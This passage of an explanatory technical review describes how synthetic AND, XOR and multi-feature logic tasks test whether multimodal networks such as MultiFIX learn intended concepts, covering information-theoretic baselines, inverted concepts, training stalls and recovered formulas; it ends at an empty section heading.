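# Synthetic logic tasks (AND, XOR and multi-feature rules) as tests of whether a model learns the intended concepts

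## What a synthetic logic task is and what it can measure

A synthetic logic task is an artificial dataset in which the designer picks a few properties of the input and computes every label from them with a logical formula. Researchers use these tasks to check whether a trained model relies on those properties or reaches the right labels some other way. Ordinary datasets rarely allow this check because nobody has written down which properties matter or how they combine.

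Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) built a typical example in *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*. They generated 1,000 images of 200 × 200 pixels and paired each with a table row of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. A circle, a rectangle and a triangle each appear in an image with probability one half, in varying sizes and colours, and the team randomly recoloured 10,000 pixels of every image as noise. The label depends on whether the image contains a circle and whether the number x1 in the row is greater than x2. In the AND version, the label is 1 when both conditions hold, and in the XOR (exclusive or) version, it is 1 when exactly one holds. The rectangle, the triangle and the other eight numbers do not affect the label.

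The concepts in this task are "contains a circle" and "x1 is greater than x2". A concept is a human-meaningful property of an input from which the label, the answer the model has to output, follows. The two modalities, or types of input data, are the image and the table row. During training, the MultiFIX network receives images, rows and labels, but nothing in the data marks which images contain a circle. If the network develops an internal number that tracks whether an image contains a circle, it has learned this from the labels alone.

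Designers often make such internal numbers visible by adding a bottleneck to the model, which is a narrow layer that all information about the input must pass through. The MultiFIX network has one part that processes the image, one that processes the table row, and a fusion block that combines their results into a prediction. Each of the two processing parts can pass at most three numbers to the fusion block, so a researcher can compare each number with the true concepts and see what it represents.

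A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives every value in its bottleneck a name in advance. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, describe it as two functions in sequence. A concept encoder g turns the input x into k concept values, and a label predictor f turns those values into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires examples with the true concept values as well as the label. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give the example of a model that infers whether a skin lesion shows dots or streaks, then predicts melanoma from those findings. A clinician who sees that the model has missed the streaks can overwrite that value and rerun the label predictor. Researchers call this an intervention.

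The usual score for these tasks is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, because plain accuracy can be misleading when one class is more common. In the AND task, only a quarter of the examples have the label 1, so a model that always outputs 0 is right 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing, because it gets every 0 right and every 1 wrong.

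### How much one input reveals about the label

A circle appears in half of the images, x1 exceeds x2 in half of the rows, and the two facts are independent. Each of the four combinations below therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and the task reduces to logic on two independent fair bits.

| Circle | x1 > x2 | AND label | XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
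| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can use information theory to measure how much each input reveals about the label. The entropy of a label Y is H(Y) = Σ p log₂(1/p), where the sum runs over the label's possible values and p is the probability of each. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before we see any input. The mutual information between an input and the label is the average drop in this uncertainty once we see the input.

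In the AND task, the label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, so its entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. If only the image is known and it has no circle, the label is certainly 0, so no uncertainty remains. If the image has a circle, the label depends entirely on the table row and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the image alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the label. By symmetry, the table row alone also provides 0.311 bits.

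The same steps give a different result for XOR. The XOR label is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the image has a circle, the label is 1 exactly when x1 is not greater than x2, which happens half the time. If the image has no circle, the label is 1 exactly when x1 is greater than x2, which also happens half the time. The image alone therefore provides 0 bits about the label, as does the row alone, but together they provide 1 bit.

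These figures set the ceiling for a single-modality baseline, a model that receives only one type of input. For XOR, the ceiling is a balanced accuracy of 0.5. For AND, an image-only model can predict 1 whenever it detects a circle. It then labels every 1 and two thirds of the 0s correctly, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.83, but its plain accuracy is still 75%, no better than always answering 0. When a circle is present, the two labels are equally likely, so a well-trained image-only model gives them about equal probability, and small variations in training determine which one it predicts. An image-only model that detects circles perfectly can therefore have a balanced accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 0.83 on AND.

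Researchers disagree about how much information about the AND label can be obtained *only* by combining the inputs, a quantity information theorists call synergy. The obvious calculation subtracts both individual contributions from the total, 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311, and leaves 0.189 bits. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) reaches this figure by reasoning that two independent inputs cannot carry overlapping information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that they can. A 0 on either input settles the label, so the two inputs can provide some of the same information about it even though neither reveals anything about the other. Under the definition that Liang, Cheng and colleagues use in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023), the inputs share the whole 0.31 bits that each provides, and the synergy is 0.5 bits.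 A newer definition in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) counts only what can be disclosed about the label without disclosing anything about either input, and gives 0.311 bits.

The rival definitions all agree that for XOR the entire bit is synergy. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) point out that each input supplies zero bits individually, so there is no shared or unique information and only synergy remains.

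### Why XOR became the standard test of combining inputs

If a model reliably scores above 0.5 on XOR, it must have used both inputs, so a researcher can establish this without inspecting the model's internals. The same score on AND doesn't show this, because a model that ignores one modality can still score above 0.5.

Current multimodal research relies on this property. *SynIB* (2026), which introduces a training method meant to strengthen the use of synergy, tests it on an XOR task in which one of the two modalities contains an extra feature that correlates with the label during training but not at test time. The training set is deliberately limited to 300 examples so that the extra feature has a real chance of dominating. A model that relies on this feature fails on the test set, which has 30,000 examples. *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment* (2026) extends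 the XOR construction to three modalities. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) uses XOR and other logic gates to validate a measuring method, because on logic data one can work out the true interactions between the inputs.

But the guarantee depends on the bits being fair. If 90% of the images contained a circle, the XOR label would nearly always be the opposite of "x1 is greater than x2", and a model given only the table could reach 90% accuracy. The table would supply about 0.53 bits of information about the label instead of 0. A designer who wants XOR to test whether a model combines the concepts has to balance them, and real-world datasets are seldom balanced this way.

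XOR also defeats the simplest kind of classifier. A linear threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 when the total is at least zero. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each row of the truth table:

- b < 0
- w₂ + b ≥ 0
- w₁ + b ≥ 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

XOR requires w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. It also requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both sums. A unit can compute AND, however, by outputting 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0. According to the lecture notes *The XOR Problem*, a linear threshold can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two bits, all except XOR and its complement.

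Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The book's theorem is more general. As Liu (2023) restates it in *Reading Perceptrons*, a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can compute parity (whether an odd number of inputs are 1) only if at least one hidden unit receives every input. For two inputs, parity is XOR, and such a unit has to supply the product term in the formula XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Small networks with a hidden layer learned XOR without much trouble in the 1980s. CMU's *XOR*, a benchmark description that Scott Fahlman maintained at Carnegie Mellon University, called XOR the most popular learning benchmark in the literature of the time.

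The four conditions still contradict each other if we replace the weighted inputs with any score computed from the image and any score computed from the table row, however deep the networks that produce them. A multimodal system that scores each modality separately and adds the scores therefore cannot compute XOR. It needs a component in which the inputs interact. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) demonstrates this with a continuous relative of XOR, in which a model must decide whether the dot product of two random vectors is positive when each vector appears, in scrambled form, in its own modality. (If each vector has only one entry, the task is to decide whether their signs agree.) A linear model reached 52.8% accuracy on the test set, while a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel reached 99.6% and a feed-forward neural network 99.0%.

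### Labels, concepts, rule and explanation

A high score on XOR shows that a model combines its inputs, but not whether it combines the intended concepts by the intended rule. The literature uses "correct" for at least four different achievements.

Label accuracy is the least demanding thing to measure. The researcher compares the model's outputs with the true labels on held-out examples, which requires no knowledge of the concepts or rules. Almost all benchmarks on real data measure only label accuracy.

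A model has correct concepts when its internal concept values match the true ones. The usual measure is concept accuracy, which requires a dataset that records every concept's true value for every example.

A label predictor has learned the correct rule if it gives the designer's answer for every combination of concepts, including those absent from training. Suppose that no training example contains both a circle and a row with x1 greater than x2. XOR and ordinary OR then agree on all the training data, so a model that has learned the concepts perfectly may learn OR and still label every training example correctly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of failure in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They observed in their experiments that it often stems from a bias of learned label predictors towards rules simpler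 than the true one.

Finally, a person can extract an explanation from the model, such as a heat map over the image or a short formula that stands in for part of the network. The explanation is correct if it describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. A heat map that highlights a circle shows where the network is sensitive, but it looks much the same whether the network's internal number means "circle" or "no circle". An explanation that describes the model accurately can also mislead its reader about the world. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose "red light" value also switches on for pedestrians. The car correctly stops for a person crossing the road, but the explanation names a red light that isn't there.

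A model can predict the XOR task's labels correctly even if it has learned one concept backwards. For example, it could detect circles properly but set its table value to 1 when x1 is not greater than x2. Its labels would still be correct if its label predictor output 1 when the two internal values are equal.

| Circle | x1 > x2 | Model's table value | True XOR label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
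| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every label is right, but the table concept has zero accuracy. The label predictor computes the complement of XOR, so a literal comparison would mark the rule as wrong too. This is an equivalent relabelling, in which the model inverts a concept and changes the rule to compensate. Malafaia and colleagues found inverted concepts in their trained AND and XOR models.

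Average concept accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a model has failed. Over the two concepts it is 50%, the same as random values would score, although the model's internal values completely determine both true concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues propose a more forgiving standard, under which a model has the "intended semantics" if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible changes such as negation, and if its label predictor undoes those changes before applying the designer's rule. The inverted model meets this standard. That seems right when the internal values have no names, because a researcher then has to work out what each value stands for anyway, and finding "no circle" is as good as finding "circle".

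Some models are given the logical rule and learn only the concepts, so each concept value has a fixed meaning from the start. Marconato and colleagues show that XOR does not ensure that these models learn the intended concepts. If a model inverts both bits, every concept it reports is false, but the labels stay the same because (1 − a) XOR (1 − b) equals a XOR b. They call a wrong mapping that still yields correct labels under the given rule a reasoning shortcut, and researchers have since developed ways to count how many of these shortcuts a task permits. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes the concept assignment as "semantically wrong but logically indistinguishable from the correct one" when labels are the only supervision.

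Inverted concepts cause practical problems when a person relies on their names to correct the model. A user who sees a circle in an image but finds "circle" set to 0 will change it to 1. In the model that has inverted both bits, this flips one input to the XOR and turns a correct label into a wrong one.

### Why researchers want a known ground truth

Telling these cases apart requires the true concept values and the true rule, and real datasets seldom include either. Recording concepts is expensive because each example in a dataset with m concepts needs m additional annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and examined the ten datasets that those papers used most. The most popular, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 recorded attributes, appears in 72 of the papers. All ten datasets have defects; by the team's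 assessment, six contain noisy concept labels, five lack some values, and eight include concepts on which annotators could reasonably disagree.

Nobody knows the true rule by which wing colour and bill shape determine the species in those bird photographs, and for many medical diagnoses it is doubtful that a complete rule over the recorded findings exists. When a model does poorly on such data, the cause may be its architecture, the annotations, or an unrecorded concept, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that current evaluations can confuse these causes. When a model does well, label accuracy cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, as Marconato and colleagues stress, and the measures that could reveal one need concept annotations, which are often absent.

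A synthetic task supplies all of this by construction, but its world contains only one circle and ten numbers. Malafaia and colleagues consider a known ground truth important for studying what their method can and cannot do, but say the method's value still has to be confirmed on real datasets.

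## A circle and a threshold: the AND and XOR tasks of MultiFIX

MultiFIX is a neural network for predictions that depend on both an image and a row of numbers, such as a diagnosis based on a photograph of the skin and the patient's age. Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues introduced the model in *MultiFIX* (2024) and published a revised version in 2025. They want doctors to be able to read what the model computes. *Learning multimodal explainable AI models from medical images and tabular data* (Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, 2025) applies it to melanoma risk. The AND and XOR tasks let researchers compare what the model computes with concepts that are known exactly.

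### How the model works

The image goes into a ResNet, a standard image network that has already learned general visual patterns from a large photo collection. Britton (2025) describes the layers in *Evolving MultiFIX*, a master's thesis supervised by members of the same team. An 18-layer ResNet turns the 120,000 numbers of a 200 × 200 pixel colour image into 512, and two further layers reduce these to 128 and then to at most three numbers, the image features.

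The table row goes into a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. It has three hidden layers of 128 units and also outputs at most three features. The fusion block is another perceptron of the same design. It takes the image and table features side by side and outputs a probability for the label.

The team uses a grid search to choose the number of features for each modality. The search tests zero, one, two or three features per modality, together with several training settings, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss (the error measure that training minimises). Since zero is an option, the search can discard a modality altogether.

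After training, the team explains the image block with heat maps and replaces the other two blocks with formulas. The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which measures how sensitive an image feature is to each pattern detected in the network's last convolutional block. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps of where those patterns occur, weighted by sensitivity, to produce a heat map that is brightest where the image contributes most to the feature. The ResNet stays in the model, so the image features have no formula.

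The formulas come from GP-GOMEA, an evolutionary algorithm. It represents each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Starting from a random population, it repeatedly copies parts of one formula into another and keeps a change only if the fit doesn't get worse. A formula fits well if it reproduces the outputs of the network block it is meant to replace. Some formulas compute the table features from the row's ten numbers, and another computes the label from all the features. In the 2025 version, the trees can be two or three levels deep and contain arithmetic, comparisons, AND, OR and if-then-else.

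### Three tasks and six ways of training

The 2025 dataset, described earlier, pairs each of 1,000 noisy images of shapes with a row of ten random numbers. Besides AND and XOR, the team built a four-class task from the concepts "contains a circle" and "x1 is greater than x2". The label is 0 if neither is true, 1 if only the comparison is true, 2 if only the circle concept is true, and 3 if both are true.

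Malafaia and colleagues trained the network on each task in six ways. Some of these used an autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them.

- **End-to-end:** all three blocks start training together.
- **Hybrid, autoencoder:** the image block starts with weights from an autoencoder, and then everything trains together.
- **Hybrid, single-modality:** the image and table blocks start with weights from models that learned to predict the label from one modality, and then everything trains together.
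- **Sequential, autoencoder:** the image block keeps its autoencoder weights frozen while the other two blocks train.
- **Sequential, autoencoder, unfrozen:** the same, but the image block joins the training after 15 passes through the data.
- **Sequential, single-modality:** the image and table blocks keep their single-modality weights frozen, and only the fusion block trains.

The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of balanced accuracy over five splits of the data into training and validation sets. The first row shows what a single-modality model could score in theory if it recognised its own concept perfectly.

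| Model | AND | XOR | Four-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modality, in theory | 0.5 to 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image only | 0.607 ± 0.041 | 0.502 ± 0.027 | 0.485 ± 0.004 |
| Table only | 0.693 ± 0.034 | 0.552 ± 0.020 | 0.453 ± 0.014 |
| End-to-end | 0.939 ± 0.029 | 0.899 ± 0.023 | 0.823 ± 0.038 |
| Hybrid, autoencoder | 0.925 ± 0.022 | 0.902 ± 0.020 | 0.858 ± 0.036 |
| Hybrid, single-modality | 0.923 ± 0.014 | 0.918 ± 0.017 | 0.919 ± 0.007 |
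| Sequential, autoencoder | 0.881 ± 0.032 | 0.812 ± 0.031 | 0.691 ± 0.061 |
| Sequential, autoencoder, unfrozen | 0.914 ± 0.038 | 0.894 ± 0.046 | 0.849 ± 0.053 |
| Sequential, single-modality | 0.901 ± 0.029 | 0.766 ± 0.041 | 0.742 ± 0.055 |

On AND and XOR, all six fused models beat both single-modality models by a statistically significant margin. The ranking among the six is much less certain. The test has little power because there are only five scores per model and a correction for many comparisons, so even the gap between 0.918 and 0.766 on XOR is not significant. The team also chose each model's settings by its loss over the five divisions, so the averages are probably slightly optimistic.

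### The baselines against the theory

The AND baselines look weak, but that doesn't mean the networks failed to recognise their concepts. Suppose an image-only model detects every circle and answers 1 for a share r of the images that contain one. It then gets a share r of the true 1s right and a share r/3 of the true 0s wrong, so its balanced accuracy is

(r + 1 − r/3) / 2 = 1/2 + r/3.

The value of r can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which side of the decision threshold the model's probabilities fall. A perfect circle detector would score 0.607 if r were 0.32, and a perfect comparison of x1 and x2 would score 0.693 if r were 0.58. Fusion on AND should therefore be compared with 0.833, the highest score any single-modality model can reach. All six fused models exceed it on average, the lowest by only about 0.05.

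The four-class task shows more clearly how well the single-modality networks learned, because the threshold has no effect on it. An image-only model can separate classes 0 and 1 from classes 2 and 3, but it has to guess within each pair. Whether it answers 3 for every circle image or alternates between 2 and 3, it averages 0.5 across those two classes. In general, a single-modality model's score is half its balanced accuracy on its own concept, apart from chance variation. The measured scores of 0.485 and 0.453 therefore imply that the image network recognised circles with about 97% accuracy and the table network got the comparison right about 91% of the time.

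These two figures also roughly predict the fused scores. If the blocks make independent errors at these rates and the fusion block applies the right rule, the model should score about 0.88 on the four-class task, 0.88 on XOR and 0.92 on AND. The best measured scores are slightly higher, at 0.919, 0.918 and 0.939. Much of the fused models' remaining error could therefore come from misrecognising the concepts, for example in rows where x1 and x2 are nearly equal. These errors affect AND less because a wrong comparison doesn't change the label when the image has no circle, whereas in XOR an error in either concept flips the label unless the other concept is wrong too.

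The table-only score of 0.552 on XOR is higher than the 0.5 expected in theory. A model that guesses on 1,000 balanced examples would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.016, and this score differs by more than three times that. One possible cause is an imbalance in the sample, since a single modality is limited to chance on XOR only when the concepts are balanced. Imbalance alone would explain the score if about 55% of the images contained a circle, which would itself be unusual. Choosing the best of many training settings could also have raised the score, so a smaller imbalance might be enough. Malafaia and colleagues do not explain the figure, and their test found no significant difference between it and the image-only score of 0.502. A fused model on a dataset of this size should therefore score well above 0.55 before anyone credits it with combining the inputs, and all six fused models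 do.

The sequential single-modality strategy's score of 0.766 is also surprising. Its image and table blocks were trained separately on XOR labels, which carry no information about either concept, and then frozen. But the fusion block could only reach 0.766 if their features carried information about circles as well as the comparison. The pre-trained ResNet may have passed on some shape information regardless of the labels, and the table network may have learned the comparison from the same imbalance that could explain its 0.552. The published scores aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

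### Why XOR can stall

XOR is also harder to learn than AND, for a reason that has to do with how neural networks train. Let s be +1 if the image contains a circle and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 if x1 is greater than x2 and −1 otherwise. The labels are then

XOR = 1/2 − st/2

AND = 1/4 + s/4 + t/4 + st/4.

The AND label contains s and t as separate terms, so each concept partly predicts the label on its own. In the XOR label, s and t appear only as a product.

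Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a weight w in the image block is the average over all examples of

(p − y) × ∂z/∂w,

where y is the true label, p is the predicted probability that it is 1, and z is the fusion block's raw output before its conversion into a probability.

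Now suppose the table block outputs the same number for every row. The prediction p and the derivative ∂z/∂w then depend only on the image. The XOR label is 1 half the time whatever the image shows, so we can replace y with 1/2 in the average, and the expected gradient becomes the average of (p − 1/2) × ∂z/∂w. This pulls the predictions towards 1/2 and is zero when they all equal 1/2. It never pushes the image block towards detecting circles. The same argument applies to the table block when the image block outputs a constant.

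To see how training can escape, suppose that all predictions are at 1/2 and the table feature T is still nearly constant. Let k be the fusion block's sensitivity to T, which may vary with the image. Because the image and the row are independent, the gradient for a weight v in the table block is

1/2 × average(s × k) × average(t × ∂T/∂v).

The first average is zero unless the fusion block responds differently to the table feature when a circle is present. An untrained network may do this slightly by chance, but the effect is usually small, so the table block learns slowly at first. Its learning speeds up once the image feature begins to track circles, which depends on the table feature becoming useful. On AND, the separate s and t terms give each block a direction to learn in from the start.

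These averages describe unlimited data. In a training set of 800 examples, some chance correlations between images and labels remain, and a large image network can lower its training loss by memorising them, though this doesn't help on new images.

### The 2024 failure and the 2025 success

The first version of MultiFIX got stuck in this way. Malafaia and colleagues used 1,000 images, each showing either a circle or a rectangle and paired with a row of 15 numbers. The label was the XOR of an image concept (the shape is a circle) and a table concept (three particular numbers in the row add up to more than 1.5). End-to-end training scored 0.495 ± 0.018, no better than guessing. The table block produced nearly the same value for every row, and the image block overfitted to compensate.

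The blocks could learn the concepts. When trained directly on the true concept values, the image block reached 0.982 and the table block 0.975. The same paper reports an end-to-end model that scored 0.995 on a four-class task with only 200 examples of stars and squares paired with rows of 20 numbers. That task uses different data, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the gradient argument, since each concept in a four-class task predicts part of the label on its own.

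The team then gave the image block a head start by training it as an autoencoder. To rebuild a picture, an autoencoder has to retain some information about the shapes in it, so its features are likely to vary with circles before any label arrives. In terms of the formula above, this makes it easier for average(s × k) to move away from zero. The results improved in stages:

| 2024 training method | XOR balanced accuracy |
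|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.495 ± 0.018 |
| Autoencoder weights | 0.652 ± 0.190 |
| Autoencoder weights, frozen throughout | 0.778 ± 0.123 |
| Autoencoder weights, frozen and later released, with tuned settings | 0.965 ± 0.014 |

The standard deviation of 0.190 suggests that each run either succeeded or failed outright. Two runs at 0.88 and three at 0.5, for example, would give almost exactly this average and spread. Freezing the image block forces the table block to learn first, using the preliminary image features. Unfreezing the image block later lets both improve together. The last step also included a search over learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and when to unfreeze, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 0.778 to 0.965 to unfreezing. The final score is about as high as the accuracy of the two blocks allows, since blocks with independent errors and accuracies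 of 0.982 and 0.975 would give the right XOR label about 96% of the time.

Malafaia and colleagues blame backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, because XOR makes it hard to identify which block caused an error. For a three-input XOR, where the same remedy failed, they add that images with the same concepts can have opposite labels and so push the image block in opposite directions. They also suspect saddle points, where the gradient vanishes even though better solutions exist.

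A year later, plain end-to-end training scored 0.899 on XOR. This doesn't seem to be a lucky result, since Britton obtained 0.919 on XOR and 0.930 on AND with the 2025 dataset design, using a test set kept apart from the search for settings. (The thesis also describes initialising the image block from an autoencoder, so its runs may be closer to the hybrid strategy than to plain end-to-end training.) Several things changed between the two versions:

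| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Image concept | Circle rather than rectangle | Circle present, among up to three shapes |
| Numbers per row | 15 | 10 |
| Table concept | Sum of three numbers above 1.5 | x1 greater than x2 |
| Table block | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers of 128 units |
| Fusion block | Adjusted by hand | Same design as the table block |
| Features per modality | One | Up to three, chosen by search |
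| Learning rates tried | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |

Any of these factors could have helped. Having several features per modality, for instance, raises the chance that one of them happens to track the concept at the start, and Britton's search selected two image features and two table features for XOR. The learning rate is a less likely cause because both searches included 0.001, the value Britton's search selected. But nobody has published an experiment that changes these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The gradient argument explains why XOR training can stall, but it doesn't predict how long a given network will stay stuck.

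### Reading the recovered formulas

For each task, Malafaia and colleagues chose the training strategy with the best average score and extracted the formulas from one model trained with it. The scores below are for those single models, so they differ from the averages above.

| Task | Image feature is high for | Table feature is high for | Recovered rule | Network's score | Score with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
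| AND | Circle | x1 not greater than x2 | 1 if image feature is high and table feature is low | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| XOR | Circle | x1 not greater than x2 | 1 if both are high or both are low | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| Four-class | No circle | x1 greater than x2 | 2 or 3 if image feature is low, otherwise 0 or 1; a high table feature gives the larger number | 0.920 | 0.995 |

All three models inverted one concept, and in each case the rule compensates. The XOR formula outputs 1 if both features are above their thresholds (0.3 for the table feature, 0.7 for the image feature) or if neither is, which is the equivalent relabelling worked through earlier. The 2024 four-class model inverted both concepts. Its formula is 3 − T − 2I, where T is the table feature and I is 1 for a star. The intended label is 2 × square + A, where A is the true table concept. The two expressions are equal if I = 1 − square and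 T = 1 − A.

Inversion should happen often, because flipping the sign of a feature along with the weights that the fusion block applies to it leaves the network's predictions and loss unchanged. With one useful feature per modality, there are four equally good combinations of signs, and only one matches the designer's names. An inverted feature is therefore not evidence of poor training. In the four-class model, the team recognised the inversion because the image feature was very low, and its heat map faint, when a circle was present. They stress that finding such equivalent solutions requires explaining every part of the model.

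Britton measures concept recovery as the absolute correlation between each feature and its true concept, averaged over the two modalities, so a feature that inverts its concept scores as well as one that matches it. The thesis applies this measure to a different training method, in which an evolutionary algorithm proposes target values for the features, the blocks train on those targets, and the whole network then trains on the labels. On XOR, solutions with a lower training loss tended to have features that correlated more strongly with the true concepts. On AND, there was no such relationship, and models could predict labels reasonably well even when their features did not correlate with the concepts.

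The AND result suggests that accurate labels don't show that a model has learned the intended concepts, though this may partly reflect the use of correlation as the measure. Correlation only measures linear relationships. A feature that is near 0.5 for images without a circle and near either 0 or 1 for images with one could have a correlation of about zero with the concept, yet a fusion block could still use it to detect the circle.

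In two of the three 2025 models, the formulas scored higher than the network blocks they replaced. This is probably because the intended comparison is a single operator in the formula language, so a formula can represent the boundary between x1 and x2 exactly, while the network only approximates it. If so, the gain depends on the designer choosing a concept that is easy to write in that language.

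The 2024 XOR model's score, by contrast, fell when formulas replaced the table and fusion blocks. Malafaia and colleagues point to the fixed cut-off of 0.5 that they used to turn features into binary values. But the table formula also leaves out x0. The intended concept is x0 + x1 + x2 > 1.5, and the recovered formula is 2x2 + x1 > 1.1. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the two agree on only about 73% of rows, and no formula without x0 could agree on more than about 79%. The network itself could hardly have scored 0.965 on the labels with such a poor version of the table concept, so the formula, though easy to read, misdescribes what the network learned.

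In 2024 the team excluded XOR from GP-GOMEA's operators because including it would have made the search for the XOR rule trivial. This made the search only slightly harder, since a formula from another task in the same paper contains the equality operator, and the 2025 list includes both "equal" and "not equal". For two binary values, "not equal" is XOR, and "equal" is its complement. Once the network had learned features that separated the concepts, GP-GOMEA needed only one of these operators and a suitable threshold for each feature.

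## Rules with several features per input: composition and three-input XOR

The AND and XOR tasks need only one concept from each modality, but real predictions often depend on several findings in the same image or table row. Malafaia and colleagues therefore also tested MultiFIX on a rule with two concepts per modality, called the Multifeature problem, and on an XOR of three concepts. Both tasks were much harder to learn, and the Multifeature models were also harder to interpret.

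### Two versions of the Multifeature rule

The rule has two versions. In 2024, Malafaia and colleagues used

AND(AND(circle, A), OR(rectangle, B)),

where A means x0 + x1 + x2 > 1.5 and B means x3 + 2x4 + x5 > 2. Each of the four concepts is true half the time, so the label is 1 in 3/16 of the examples. The image-only model scored 0.586 ± 0.055, the table-only model 0.590 ± 0.047 and the fused model 0.789 ± 0.095. The fused model's lead was statistically significant.

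An average of 0.789 does not establish that a model combined its inputs. A model that answers 1 for every image with a circle gets all the 1s right and 5/13 of the 0s wrong, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.808 without using the table. A network trained in the usual way is unlikely to learn this strategy, because only 3/8 of circle images have the label 1 and the network will normally output the more likely answer.

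The formula extracted from this model compares an expression for "circle and A" with a sum for "rectangle or B", and outputs 1 if the two are equal. The intended rule requires both to be true, so the formula is wrong when both are 0. It is also wrong when all four features are present, because the sum is then 2 and the formula outputs 0. With ideal features of exactly 0 or 1, these two faults would mislabel a quarter of all inputs and give a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The formula for A was also faulty. It was x0 + x1(x7 + x5) + x2 < 1.4, an inverted version of A with two irrelevant numbers in it. Since x7 + x5 averages 1, this formula is roughly right on average but wrong on many individual rows. Malafaia and colleagues concluded that the training had been unsatisfactory but the explanation had worked, since it showed which cases the model would get wrong.

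The 2025 rule is

OR(AND(circle, x1 > x2), AND(no triangle, x3 > x4)).

Malafaia and colleagues again generated each shape with probability one half. The table below shows what is still undecided once the image is known. Each row covers a quarter of the images.

| Circle | Triangle | The label is 1 when | Chance of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x1 > x2 or x3 > x4 | 3/4 |
| Yes | Yes | x1 > x2 | 1/2 |
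| No | No | x3 > x4 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Never | 0 |

The label is 1 in 7/16 of the examples. Suppose an image-only model recognises both shapes perfectly and outputs the more likely label. It answers 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, but the two middle rows are ties. If it answers 0 for the ties, it gets 3/7 of the 1s and 8/9 of the 0s right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.659. If it answers 1 for the ties, it gets all the 1s and 4/9 of the 0s right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.722. The same range applies to a table-only model, because the two comparisons have the same role in the rule as "circle" and "no triangle".

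| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One modality, in theory | 0.659 to 0.722 |
| Image only | 0.655 ± 0.006 |
| Table only | 0.674 ± 0.028 |
| End-to-end | 0.798 ± 0.044 |
| Hybrid, autoencoder | 0.799 ± 0.054 |
| Hybrid, single-modality | 0.798 ± 0.058 |
| Sequential, autoencoder | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
| Sequential, autoencoder, unfrozen | 0.766 ± 0.077 |
| Sequential, single-modality | 0.743 ± 0.018 |

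Both single-modality models scored about 0.722, the theoretical ceiling for a model that sees only one modality. The three best fused models beat that ceiling by almost 0.08. The sequential autoencoder model fell below it, so its score could have come from one modality alone.

The only one of these differences to pass the significance test was between the image-only model and the sequential single-modality model, one of the weaker fused models. This odd result comes from the variation between the five data splits, or folds. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if the correction for multiple comparisons covers all of them, a difference has to average about 3.3 times its standard deviation across the folds to pass. The hybrid autoencoder model beat the image-only model by 0.144, only about 2.7 times the standard deviation of 0.054, while the sequential single-modality model's lead of 0.088 was almost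 five times its standard deviation of 0.018. Malafaia and colleagues likewise blame the high variance and the small number of folds. The failed tests are therefore poor evidence that fusion didn't help, though they also leave the ranking of the fused models open.

MultiFIX's score of 0.80 is low given what its network blocks can do. If it recognised shapes and comparisons as accurately as the four-class task suggested (about 97% and 91%) and applied the right rule, it would score about 0.91. The 0.11 difference suggests that the network either failed to extract some of the concepts from these labels or combined them wrongly.

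### What the image features contained

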